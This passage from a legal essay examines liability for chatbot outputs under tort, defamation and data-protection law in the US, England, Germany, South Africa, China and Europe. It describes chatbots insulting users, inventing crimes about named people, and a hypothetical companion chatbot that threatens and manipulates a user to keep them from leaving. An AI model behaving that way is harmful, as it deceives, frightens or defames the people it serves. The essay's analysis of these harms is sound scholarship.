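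A more ambitious answer is to change the legal test. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law treat AI programs as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. People and companies would still be responsible. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the companies behind an AI program would have to take reasonable care in designing, training and running it. Ayres and Balkin compare the program to an agent acting for a principal, and they argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software.

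Ayres and Balkin also respond to the worry about free speech. Courts require proof of a culpable state of mind partly because people who fear liability for honest mistakes will censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not fall silent out of fear. But companies do respond to liability. A developer facing a lawsuit for every cruel sentence might train a model to avoid dark humour, frank criticism and fiction with unpleasant characters, and users who wanted those things would lose them. Ayres and Balkin reply that the listener's interest does not normally earn speech more protection than the speaker's interest would. That may be right as doctrine, but users would still lose the speech they wanted.

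The proposal also has less precedent than they suggest. They cite a Restatement comment to show that tort law already ascribes intentions, but that comment is about people who *know* that harm is certain or substantially certain to follow, which is a much narrower category than foreseeable harm.

Ayres and Balkin work through defamation and copyright, where a standard of reasonable care helps the plaintiff. It would help much less with emotional distress. Once a court replaces intent with reasonable care, Reddy's claim looks like one for negligence, and American law deliberately restricts negligence claims for purely emotional harm. To help him, a court would also have to lift that restriction for AI, and Ayres and Balkin do not explain why it should.

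*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a narrower approach, listing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It draws on experiments in which AI agents pursued goals persistently and formed their own strategies. By that measure, a chatbot's month-long effort to stop a user from leaving would look far more intentional than Gemini's single unexpected message.

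### Why carelessness is usually not enough

A careless driver who breaks someone's leg must pay for the pain as well as the hospital bill, but if the driver only upsets someone, American courts generally refuse compensation unless an exception applies. Open Casebook's *Emotional and Economic Harms* lists the usual limits. Depending on the state, plaintiffs may have to show that the distress had physical consequences, that they were in the zone of danger, or that they had a close relationship with someone who was hurt.

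Courts are cautious about compensating distress mainly because so many people could claim it. Rabin (2009) traces this caution to an old fear that a flood of claims would crush defendants with liability. Oregon's Supreme Court still took that fear seriously in *Philibert v. Kluser*, a case brought by two boys who had watched a truck kill their brother. The court dropped its rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a physical impact, but it refused to compensate all foreseeable distress because liability might then be unlimited. Courts also worry that distress is easy to fake. And much lawful behaviour, such as firing an employee, predictably makes people miserable.

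These reasons apply only partly to chatbots. Logs make it fairly easy to check that the user received the message, though not how much it hurt. The number of claims is also less worrying than it sounds. At the earlier hypothetical rate of five abusive replies a day, a service would face at most about 1,800 such claims a year, and few of those users would have suffered serious harm. But a rule that covered every upsetting reply, including accurate bad news and honest criticism, would allow far more claims. The case for reform is therefore stronger if the duty is limited to serious harm from clearly abusive output.

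Section 47 of the Restatement (Third) already contains two exceptions, both for serious emotional harm. Section 47(a) covers people who suffer that harm because someone's negligence put them in danger of immediate bodily harm. *Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* explains that this includes near misses, so a pedestrian almost hit by a speeding car may recover for the fright. Reddy was at his computer and in no such danger. A suicidal user might argue that a message urging them to die put them in danger too, but the usual cases involve an outside hazard such as a car, and courts could easily treat suicide differently.

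Section 47(b) covers activities, undertakings and relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. Traditional examples include delivering news of a death and handling a corpse. *Restatement (Third) of Torts Section 47(b) Bypasses Traditional Barriers* (Hnylka, 2021) argues that the section should also protect people whose frozen eggs, sperm or embryos a clinic loses.

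### Is a companion chatbot a special undertaking?

Section 47(b) does not cover a homework assistant, but a companion chatbot is more likely to qualify. The most useful test comes from *Hedgepeth v. Whitman-Walker Clinic* (2011), in which a clinic had wrongly told a man that he was HIV-positive and he believed it for about five years. D.C.'s highest court ruled that his claim did not require him to have been in physical danger. It recognised a duty where the defendant has taken on the care of the plaintiff's emotional well-being, or where the undertaking or relationship necessarily affects it. In either case, negligence must also be especially likely to cause serious distress.

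A user's claim over a companion chatbot is strong on the relationship part of this test. A company that sells a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner is selling an emotional relationship, so it can hardly claim surprise when customers become attached. The company could answer that its terms describe the app as entertainment and not therapy, but that answer would be weaker if its advertising promised comfort to lonely people.

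The likelihood of serious distress is harder to establish. A false HIV diagnosis would devastate nearly anyone, but some people laugh at a rude chatbot. There is also almost no proof of psychiatric injury. A plaintiff would probably do better to define the undertaking narrowly, as a companion service marketed to people who are isolated or unwell, and the carelessness as a failure to prevent threats and sustained cruelty. Serious distress seems especially likely on those facts. The evidence is too weak to support the broader claim that every companion app owes every user a duty to avoid upsetting them.

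General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because many people confide in them. The deployer does not take on emotional care merely because one user seeks it. The argument that it has done so is stronger if its own records show that the user has come to depend on the chatbot, or if it adds features meant to encourage attachment. No US court appears to have decided whether section 47(b) covers either kind of product.

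Judge Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because Character Technologies had released an app with foreseeable risks that the company could control. But Garcia's son had died, so the finding does not establish a duty towards a user whose only injury is distress.

### Countries with laws of insult and dignity

Several legal systems protect a person's feelings or dignity more directly than American law does. They tend to require less severe harm, but most still require intent or fault before a court can award money. England is a partial exception, since its law is stricter than American law on both points.

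The English rule comes from *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), in which a man falsely told a woman, as a practical joke, that her husband had been seriously injured in an accident. The shock made her ill, and the court held him liable. The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Rhodes v OPO*, where it allowed the pianist James Rhodes to publish a memoir of his childhood abuse despite fears that it would harm his son. Under the restated rule, the words must be directed at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse, the speaker must intend physical harm or severe distress, and the claimant must suffer physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

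Recklessness is not enough. The court also abolished the older practice of imputing an intention to a defendant because harm was likely, which it called "a vestige of a previous age". Ayres and Balkin want to revive a similar technique for AI. In the judges' example, a man who insults his neighbour during a quarrel and unexpectedly makes him ill is not liable, because he never meant to upset him seriously. The judges left open whether abusive words that are neither deceptive nor threatening can ever make the speaker liable. England has a separate harassment statute, but Lord Neuberger, one of the judges, thought that a single statement could not breach it. A claim like Reddy's would fail in England because it lacks both intent and illness.

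German law treats insult as a crime, even when only the victim hears it. The prosecution must prove intent, but it need only show that the speaker realised the words might be insulting and accepted that. Only human beings can commit the offence, so neither Gemini nor Google could. Civil law offers the user more, because German courts recognise a general right of personality, which protects dignity and private life, and can award damages for intentional or negligent violations. They award money only for serious violations that they cannot remedy in another way, and "Please die" might just be serious enough.

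A claimant in Germany can also seek an injunction without proving fault, which avoids the problem of intent, if the violation was unlawful and is likely to happen again. The user would still have to persuade the court that machine-generated words violate personality rights and that the company is responsible for them. An order against repeating a particular insult would also do little if the model worded the next one differently.

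South African law, which takes its approach from Roman law, compensates injury to dignity itself. A private insult can be enough, even if it causes no psychiatric illness. The claimant must feel insulted, and a reasonable person must agree that the words were insulting. But the wrong traditionally requires intention, which includes foreseeing the insult and going ahead anyway. That comes close to recklessness, so Tencent's notice of earlier abuse would help a claimant more here than in England. The claimant would still have to show that people at the company actually foresaw the insult. A user who suffers psychiatric injury can sue for negligence instead.

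In China, Jianghan could rely on the Civil Code's personality rights. Article 1024 forbids harming a person's reputation by insult or defamation, but the Code defines reputation as how society regards the person, and nobody else saw Yuanbao's remarks until he posted them. Article 990 is a better fit because it also protects interests that arise from human dignity. Compensation generally requires fault, which can be carelessness, and compensation for mental suffering requires serious mental harm. Victims can also demand that the offender stop and apologise. Tencent had already apologised, so winning a lawsuit might have given Jianghan little more.

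### Three cases compared

Suppose a chatbot sends Gemini's message, again without provocation, to a user who then develops depression that lasts for months, and a psychiatrist attributes the illness to the message. The user can now prove severe distress, and an American court could well find the words outrageous. The claim for intentional infliction would still probably fail unless the company had ignored similar incidents. In negligence, a general assistant is unlikely to come under section 47(b), though some states might allow the claim based on the depression's physical symptoms. English law would recognise the illness, but the required intent would still be missing. The user has the best chance of damages in Germany, if they can identify a precaution the company carelessly omitted.

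A different user asks a chatbot to make fun of them. It starts with their haircut and moves on to their mother, whose recent death they mentioned earlier in the conversation. The user types "stop", but the chatbot continues. The user had asked for the insults before "stop", so few courts would call them outrageous, and the company can say that it meant to amuse. The user has a stronger claim over the insults that came after. American courts are more willing to find conduct outrageous when the defendant knows that the victim is particularly vulnerable, and the conversation contained that information.

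It is hard to say whether the *company* knew it. The model had the earlier messages as input, but no employee had read them. If information in a log always counted as the company's knowledge, a large deployer would be treated as knowing almost everything its users had ever typed. A more cautious rule would count it only where the company had built a system to detect such facts and act on them, but that would reward companies that do not look. In practice the user would probably lose anyway, because one bad evening rarely amounts to severe distress. The company is in much the same position as the quarrelling neighbour in the English case.

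The strongest claim belongs to a user whose companion chatbot threatens them when they try to leave. Over several weeks, it says it will send their intimate photos to their family and that it knows where they live. It cannot send the photos and does not know the address, but the user believes it, reports the messages twice and develops an anxiety disorder. An assault claim fails because the user does not expect imminent contact. But the threats resemble the stalking and partner abuse that American courts recognise as outrageous, and the user's reports gave the company notice about this particular person. If the company did nothing, the user could realistically argue that it was reckless. They could also plead negligence under section 47(b), since the company was selling an emotional relationship.

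Intent would depend on why the chatbot behaved this way. In *Rhodes v OPO*, the judges discussed a blackmailer who makes a victim's family ill with worry. They readily inferred that he intended severe distress, because he used it to get what he wanted. The same reasoning could apply to a company that trained its chatbot to frighten departing customers into staying. It would not apply to one that had only rewarded longer conversations and failed to foresee the threats. The evidence to distinguish the two would be in the company's training instructions, test results and internal messages. The user could see these only after defeating a motion to dismiss, the company's request to end the case at the start.

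## Is it defamation when a chatbot lies about its own user?

If only the user sees a chatbot's false accusation, it is not defamation in the United States or Britain, however shocking it is. Defamation law protects what other people think of someone, and a lie that nobody else encounters doesn't change that. A user has a realistic claim only when the falsehood reaches other people, and must usually also show that the company was at fault.

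Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, told Lawfare that libel (written defamation) is, in simplified terms, a false statement of fact about a person or corporation that damages its reputation. Courts divide this into elements, and Judge Adams (2026) lists five in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case discussed below: the statement must be defamatory, it must refer to the plaintiff, the defendant must have published it to a third party, the third party must have understood its defamatory character, and the plaintiff must have suffered injury. ChatGPT's story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons was plainly defamatory and about him. But if the story appeared only in his own chat, a defamation claim would fail because the story was not published to a third party.

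American law also requires fault, and the standard depends on the plaintiff. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person suing over a matter of public concern need prove only negligence and actual injury, as Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains. That rule comes from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court counted humiliation and mental anguish as actual injury. Most chatbot users are private people. If they can prove publication and negligence, they can recover for distress without a psychiatric diagnosis or exposure to physical danger, so distress is easier to recover for in defamation than in claims for threats and insults.

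### Why somebody else must see it

The Restatement (Second) of Torts defines publication as communicating a defamatory statement, intentionally or negligently, to at least one person other than the one it defames. Storing the conversation on a server does not count, because a machine has no opinion of the user to change. An employee may read the transcript for the vendor, but American courts disagree about whether statements that circulate only inside a company count as published. A reviewer whose job is to catch false replies is also unlikely to believe one.

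OpenAI argued for a broader rule in *Walters v. OpenAI*. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the company claimed that ChatGPT's output is not publication at all, even though a journalist had read the output in question. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case but gave no reasons, so the argument remains open.

Scotland used to be an exception to the publication rule. Its courts let people sue over defamatory statements made to them alone, because Scots law compensated hurt feelings as well as lost reputation. The Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021 ended this when it took effect in August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People can now sue only if the statement reaches a third person and causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

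South African law and German criminal law can cover false accusations that nobody else hears, but both raise the same problem of intent as an American claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### When the falsehood gets out

If a colleague reads the accusation over the user's shoulder, this counts as publication only if the company intentionally or negligently communicated it to the colleague. English courts drew this distinction in cases about letters. In *Huth v Huth* (1915), a butler opened an envelope addressed to somebody else out of curiosity, and the Court of Appeal held that the sender had not published the letter to him. In *Theaker v Richardson* (1962), a husband opened his wife's letter because he took it for an election leaflet, and the sender was liable because a jury thought it natural that this would happen.

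A colleague who glances at a laptop is more like the butler. The user would have a better argument if a voice assistant spoke its replies aloud in a family kitchen, or a chatbot posted them in a group chat, because the deployer expects other people to be there.

Users often share the chat themselves, as Vidhay Reddy and Jianghan did. If their chatbots had accused them of crimes, Google and Tencent could have replied that the users spread the accusations themselves, and the law generally treats choosing to do that as consent. Most readers would also have seen the accusations as chatbot errors and not believed them.

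The position changes if the user sends the chat to a friend who reposts it without the explanation. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that future plaintiffs may sue whoever wrote the prompts or republished the output, and that a claim over republication fits traditional doctrine more naturally than one against an AI company. But the friend may have a defence of privilege or may not have been at fault, and is unlikely to have much money to pay damages.

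Some American states recognise an exception called compelled self-publication, for people who have no real choice but to repeat a false statement about themselves. In *Lewis v. Equitable Life* (1986), an insurer dismissed employees for "gross insubordination", and they had to say so when prospective employers asked why they had left. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the insurer responsible, because it could foresee that they would be asked. Other states, including Tennessee, have rejected the doctrine.

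Even where the doctrine exists, it rarely fits a chatbot user's situation. A job applicant must explain why their last employer dismissed them, but nobody has to tell an interviewer what ChatGPT made up. The user's argument would be stronger if an official process depended on the output, such as an employer requiring applicants to submit a report from an AI background-checking service.

A more likely accident is that the user passes on the falsehood without noticing it. Someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a long job application, the chatbot inserts a sentence saying they left their last job after a theft, and they send it unread. Under the Restatement, this can count as publication if the user did not realise the material was defamatory and the circumstances made it likely that they would pass it on. Companies will answer that the user should have read the draft. In its *Walters* filing, OpenAI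 quoted terms calling the output "draft language" and telling users to verify it before publishing anything.

The remaining possibility, and the most promising for the user, is that other people ask about them and get the same false story, since each of those replies is a communication to a third party. It is hard to find out whether this happened. Courts can presume that somebody read a printed newspaper article, but a chatbot composes each reply afresh. The falsehood in the user's chat may have depended on details that only they supplied, and a stranger who types the same name may get an accurate answer or one about another person with that name. The English media-law blog Inforrm points out that this variation makes it hard to establish how widely the falsehood was published and how much harm it did.

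Asking friends to test the chatbot does not help much either, because they already know the accusation is false, so it does not lower their opinion of the user.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In *Walters*, a third party did read the falsehood, and the plaintiff still lost. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts two syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. The person using ChatGPT was Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited the website AmmoLand. In May 2023, Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men had ties to.

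ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the link he had given it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed, according to the think tank AEI. It then wrote a summary anyway, which said Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked for more, it gave him a passage from the complaint and then the whole text, all invented and with the wrong case number, according to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything. Riehl knew about the real case and worked out within an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

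On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three independent grounds. The first rested on Georgia's test of whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason applied the test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read warnings that it might do so again, and had just learned that it could not open the document. She concluded that this reader would not have taken the output as fact without checking it.

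The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up random false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, and that Walters had not shown what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. She also held that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence against this.

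Walters also lost on damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, would have required him to show actual malice.

The ruling is a poor guide to how courts would decide stronger cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and draws only limited lessons from it. The ruling also came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind courts elsewhere. A plaintiff would have a quite different case if a reader had believed the story, the plaintiff had lost something as a result, and the plaintiff had hired an expert.

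Cason's reasoning on negligence is harder to avoid, because private users must prove at least negligence. A further problem, according to the same blog, is that if courts measure care against the industry's standards, a leading company such as OpenAI largely sets the standard it has to meet.

### Starbuck v. Google

The Delaware case is closer to that of a chatbot defaming its own user, because Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, appears to have obtained some of the statements himself. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October that year. According to these statements, women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had raped a minor or been accused of it, he had been convicted of assault in 2001, and he had shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One mentioned abuse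 of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says that all 22 are false, and Google does not contend that any is true.

On 24 July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in full. But Google had assumed for its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. She also had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true, and neither side has proved anything in the case so far.

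Google mainly argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements or under what circumstances. In response, he alleged that his children and colleagues had received them. He also described two strangers who approached him in 2025, a woman who asked whether the assault allegations were true and a person who believed that he had taken part in the riot. Finally, he alleged that Google's AI had generated a response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

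Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI's output about its audience while alleging that the AI constantly made things up. Adams replied that she could not assume, at this stage, that the AI's output was always false. The system might track its users and have counted correctly. If so, other people must have received some false statement about Starbuck, and she could infer in his favour that some of them had received the 22 statements. She acknowledged that only Starbuck might have seen them, and that proving others had might be challenging.

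That inference is very weak, because a language model asked how many people have read a falsehood will readily give an exact-looking number, whether or not it has any record to consult. Volokh had already criticised this kind of evidence when Starbuck filed the suit, calling the AI's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubting that they were evidence of the facts at all (*Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

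The number survived because a claim in Delaware needs only to be reasonably conceivable, which Adams describes as a test of possibility, not probability. Federal courts apply a stricter test, plausibility, and a user who relied only on a chatbot's own statement about its audience could easily lose there.

Surviving the motion still matters a great deal, because Starbuck can now ask Google for any logs that show who received what.

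Starbuck also had to allege actual malice, because both sides agreed to treat him as a public figure. He relied heavily on his earlier warnings to Google. In December 2023, he complained on X that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. He complained on X again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, Starbuck sent written notices that reached Google's legal department.

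Adams had not seen the notices and did not know which falsehoods they identified. She reasoned that they might have covered the statements in the case, and that the people responsible for the AI's output might have received them and done nothing, which would support a finding of actual malice. She also relied on the allegation that the AI had invented its sources, and on another supposed admission by the AI that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagreed with. She called this theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence.

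Google pointed to *Walters*, but Adams found it of little help for several reasons. The Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, so it knew what Riehl had seen and thought. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. The plaintiff in *Walters* had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false, while Starbuck says he told Google its output was false.

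She left Google's disclaimers for later because the complaint did not mention them and Google had not attached them. She could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

Google also argued that Starbuck had not shown damage. Adams disagreed, because Starbuck had described specific fears of an attack on himself and his family, and emotional distress is enough under Tennessee law, which Google wanted her to apply. That part of the ruling may be the most useful to a frightened user who hasn't lost a job or contract.

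Google has said publicly that the issues mostly concern Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That does not fit the 22 statements, which all date from 2025.

### Plaintiffs with clearer evidence of readers

Two other lawsuits against Google concern AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. These summaries are better suited to defamation claims than private chats are, because many people may search for the same name and get much the same answer.

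James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar results, which Starbuck's complaint did not do.

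Keene says he complained to Google in May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI, and that false statements continued until late September 2026. However, the later statements are milder, such as one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and Google may argue that some are close enough to the truth to be lawful.

The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has the clearest evidence of loss. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what they read on Google. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal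 court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). Volokh considers this case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems able to prove its losses.

Starbuck had also sued Meta in April 2025 over statements Meta's AI made about him. They settled that August, and he then advised Meta on bias in AI. The settlement may show that Meta took the risk seriously, but it sets no precedent. Feiner reports in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that, as of late 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

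The Regional Court of Munich went further in 2026, holding Google liable for an AI Overview that linked two publishers to fraud, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The court granted a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. That case also involved statements to the public, so it does not help a user who is the only person to have seen the lie.

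### Notice followed by inaction

A user who shows that other people received the falsehood must still prove fault. Actual malice depends on what the company knew, and *Walters* suggests that a company's knowledge that its chatbot sometimes invents accusations is not enough to prove even negligence.

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that a court could find actual malice if someone tells a company that its software is producing a particular false statement, the company refuses to act, and the software repeats the statement. The complaint gives the company actual notice, so its position would be similar to that of a newspaper that reprinted a story after learning that it was false. Volokh recognises that the rule would in practice require companies to set up a system for receiving complaints and blocking specific falsehoods.

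Showing that the company ignored a specific warning is a public figure's strongest argument on fault. It also helps private people, because ignoring such a warning is at least careless. A user who sees a false accusation in a private chat cannot sue over that reply, but they can report it. If the chatbot later repeats the accusation to an employer, the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

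A complaint does not prove that a statement is false, because people also complain about accurate statements that embarrass them. A report backed by a court record would count for more than a bare denial. The next falsehood may also differ from the one reported. Starbuck's complaints about Bard concerned a white supremacist, and it is hard to see how Google could have learned from them that Gemini would invent a shooting two years later. The more broadly a court defines the reported falsehood, the closer it comes to holding the company liable for hallucination in general.

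The plaintiff must also show that actual malice existed in the minds of the individuals at the company who were responsible for the publication. A newspaper story has a writer and an editor, but no single person at Google approves what Gemini tells a user. Google argued that notice to its legal department was not notice to the engineers. Adams was not prepared to say that the lawyers fell outside the group responsible for policing the output, and left the point to be decided on the evidence. If courts accept Google's argument, companies could protect themselves by keeping complaints away from their engineers. It would be more sensible for courts to ask whether the company had given someone the job of dealing with complaints.

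A private user can also try to prove negligence without having notified the vendor first. According to Jotwell, Volokh compares this to a claim that a manufacturer designed a product carelessly. The user would have to identify a better design or safeguard. How far a vendor can correct or block a false output is partly a technical question.

### Do disclaimers make belief unreasonable?

Nearly every chatbot carries a warning that it makes mistakes. When Riehl used ChatGPT, a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Companies argue that a reader who has seen the warning cannot reasonably take the answer as fact. Google made this argument about AI Overviews in the *Keene* case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

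If a general warning were enough, companies could avoid almost all liability for defamation by adding one sentence to the screen. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would then be moot. In *Walters*, Cason did not go quite that far, relying on the warnings together with Riehl's experience of ChatGPT and the specific signs that this answer was unreliable. A parent who looks up a new babysitter may have no experience with the chatbot and see no signs that its answer is unreliable.

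Volokh's *Large Libel Models* argues that disclaimers do not give AI companies immunity, partly because the person asking the question can waive their own rights by contract but not those of the person the answer defames. That reason is weaker when the defamed person is also a user who has accepted the terms. According to OpenAI's court filing, even Walters had agreed to its terms. But agreeing to check the answers one receives is different from agreeing that the company may give other people false answers about oneself, and few users would read the terms as allowing that.

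Ordinary defamation law offers a better answer. People who repeat a damaging rumour can be liable even if they call it a rumour, because listeners may believe it anyway. A chatbot's warning is vaguer, since it appears beside true and false answers alike and readers cannot use it to tell which to doubt. The allegations in these cases also suggest that people believe the answers. Wolf River says a customer cancelled a contract, and Starbuck says strangers asked him about crimes he had not committed.

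Inforrm expects the companies' argument to become harder to sustain as people rely more on AI in daily life and at work. It also suggests that a claim like Walters's would struggle in England, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, and an accusation read by one person who does not believe it is unlikely to cause any. Under that approach, a disclaimer would matter mainly as evidence of whether people believed the chatbot.

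Disclaimers are more relevant to fault, because they show that the company took some care. They help the company less after a specific complaint, because a warning that some answers may be wrong is no substitute for dealing with one the company knows to be false. In *Starbuck*, Google cited no decision on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. In *Keene*, according to Bot Mutiny, the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

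## Does data-protection law cover false statements that only the user has seen?

In Europe it does, in principle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate whether or not anyone else reads it, so it can cover a private reply that falls outside defamation law. But no European authority appears to have made a final decision on whether a chatbot's made-up claim about a person breaks that rule. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, which raises the question most starkly, has been pending since March 2025.

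### What ChatGPT wrote about Holmen

Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb took up his case, and its *Complaint* (2025) quotes the whole exchange. Holmen had asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and got a story in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In the story, a court convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder a third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

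None of this happened, but Trondheim is Holmen's home town, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to the real one. These details make the story more believable to people who know him and make it hard to argue that ChatGPT was describing someone else with the same name. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody could read the output and believe it, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

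How the reply came about is unclear. The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four rival chatbots. noyb released a screenshot but not the rest of the conversation, in which Holmen had already asked about his brother, so he may have typed some of the true details himself. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and that the story also appeared in other people's accounts, though it has not shared evidence of this. noyb also searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name to a murder.

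The failed attempts to reproduce the story are weak evidence against Holmen, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then and its answers vary anyway. Even if he supplied every true detail, he did not supply the claim about the murders. The attempts are more relevant to whether anyone else was likely to see the story, which affects compensation.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template answer. noyb then asked Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data-protection authority, to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him. noyb also asked the authority to restrict the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. It did not ask for compensation, which Holmen would have to seek in court.

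### How the GDPR applies

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes false information, because Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. A story about a named man from Trondheim with three sons is therefore personal data even if it is false.

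The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. "Processing" includes using, storing and making data available, so OpenAI processes Holmen's data when ChatGPT generates a reply about him and when the company stores that reply in his chat history.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate given the purposes of the processing, and under Article 5(2) it must be able to demonstrate compliance. This could make a large difference in a case like that of Mark Walters, who lost his American defamation claim partly because he could not show what a careful company would have done. Under the GDPR, OpenAI must show that it took reasonable steps.

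Individuals can also demand correction themselves under Article 16, and erasure under Article 17 on certain grounds, including that the processing was unlawful. The controller normally has a month to respond. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress, unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible.

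None of these provisions requires a third party to have read anything. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a dispute that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. It never passed this on to anyone, but the man was offended, and the Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data. The case was about the company's failure to get his consent, not about accuracy, but it shows that a company can break the GDPR with an unwelcome guess that no outsider sees.

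English law, which kept its own version of the GDPR after Britain left the EU, is similar. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator posted several hundred police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. Most of the officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes, but the Court of Appeal held that they could establish an infringement without showing this.

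The accuracy rule does not help users whom a chatbot merely insults, because a company cannot correct an insult.

### Is a hallucination inaccurate data?

OpenAI could argue that the accuracy rule was designed for databases. A clerk can find the wrong date in a customer's file and change it, but a language model has no file on Holmen. It produces text that is probable given the question, and the story about the pond may not have existed before he asked. Christakis (2024) concludes in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* that applying the rule in its traditional sense may be neither feasible nor appropriate.

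Christakis relies heavily on a discussion paper that the Hamburg data-protection authority published in July 2024. The authority argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training turns text into numerical patterns that no longer refer to particular people. On that view, nobody could demand that a company correct or erase anything in the model itself. Critics reply that if personal data come out of a model, they must have been in it. This argument is persuasive for a celebrity's birthday, which appears many times in the training text, but less so for the murders falsely attributed to Holmen, which the model probably made up on the spot.

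But the Hamburg authority also accepted that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a system's *output*. Its view would therefore weaken Holmen's request for fine-tuning but not defeat his complaint about the reply. Deleting the reply would achieve very little, though, because it sits in his own chat history and he is the one person sure to know it is false. He wants an assurance that ChatGPT will not repeat the story, and a right to erase existing data is poorly suited to preventing a sentence that the model has not yet generated.

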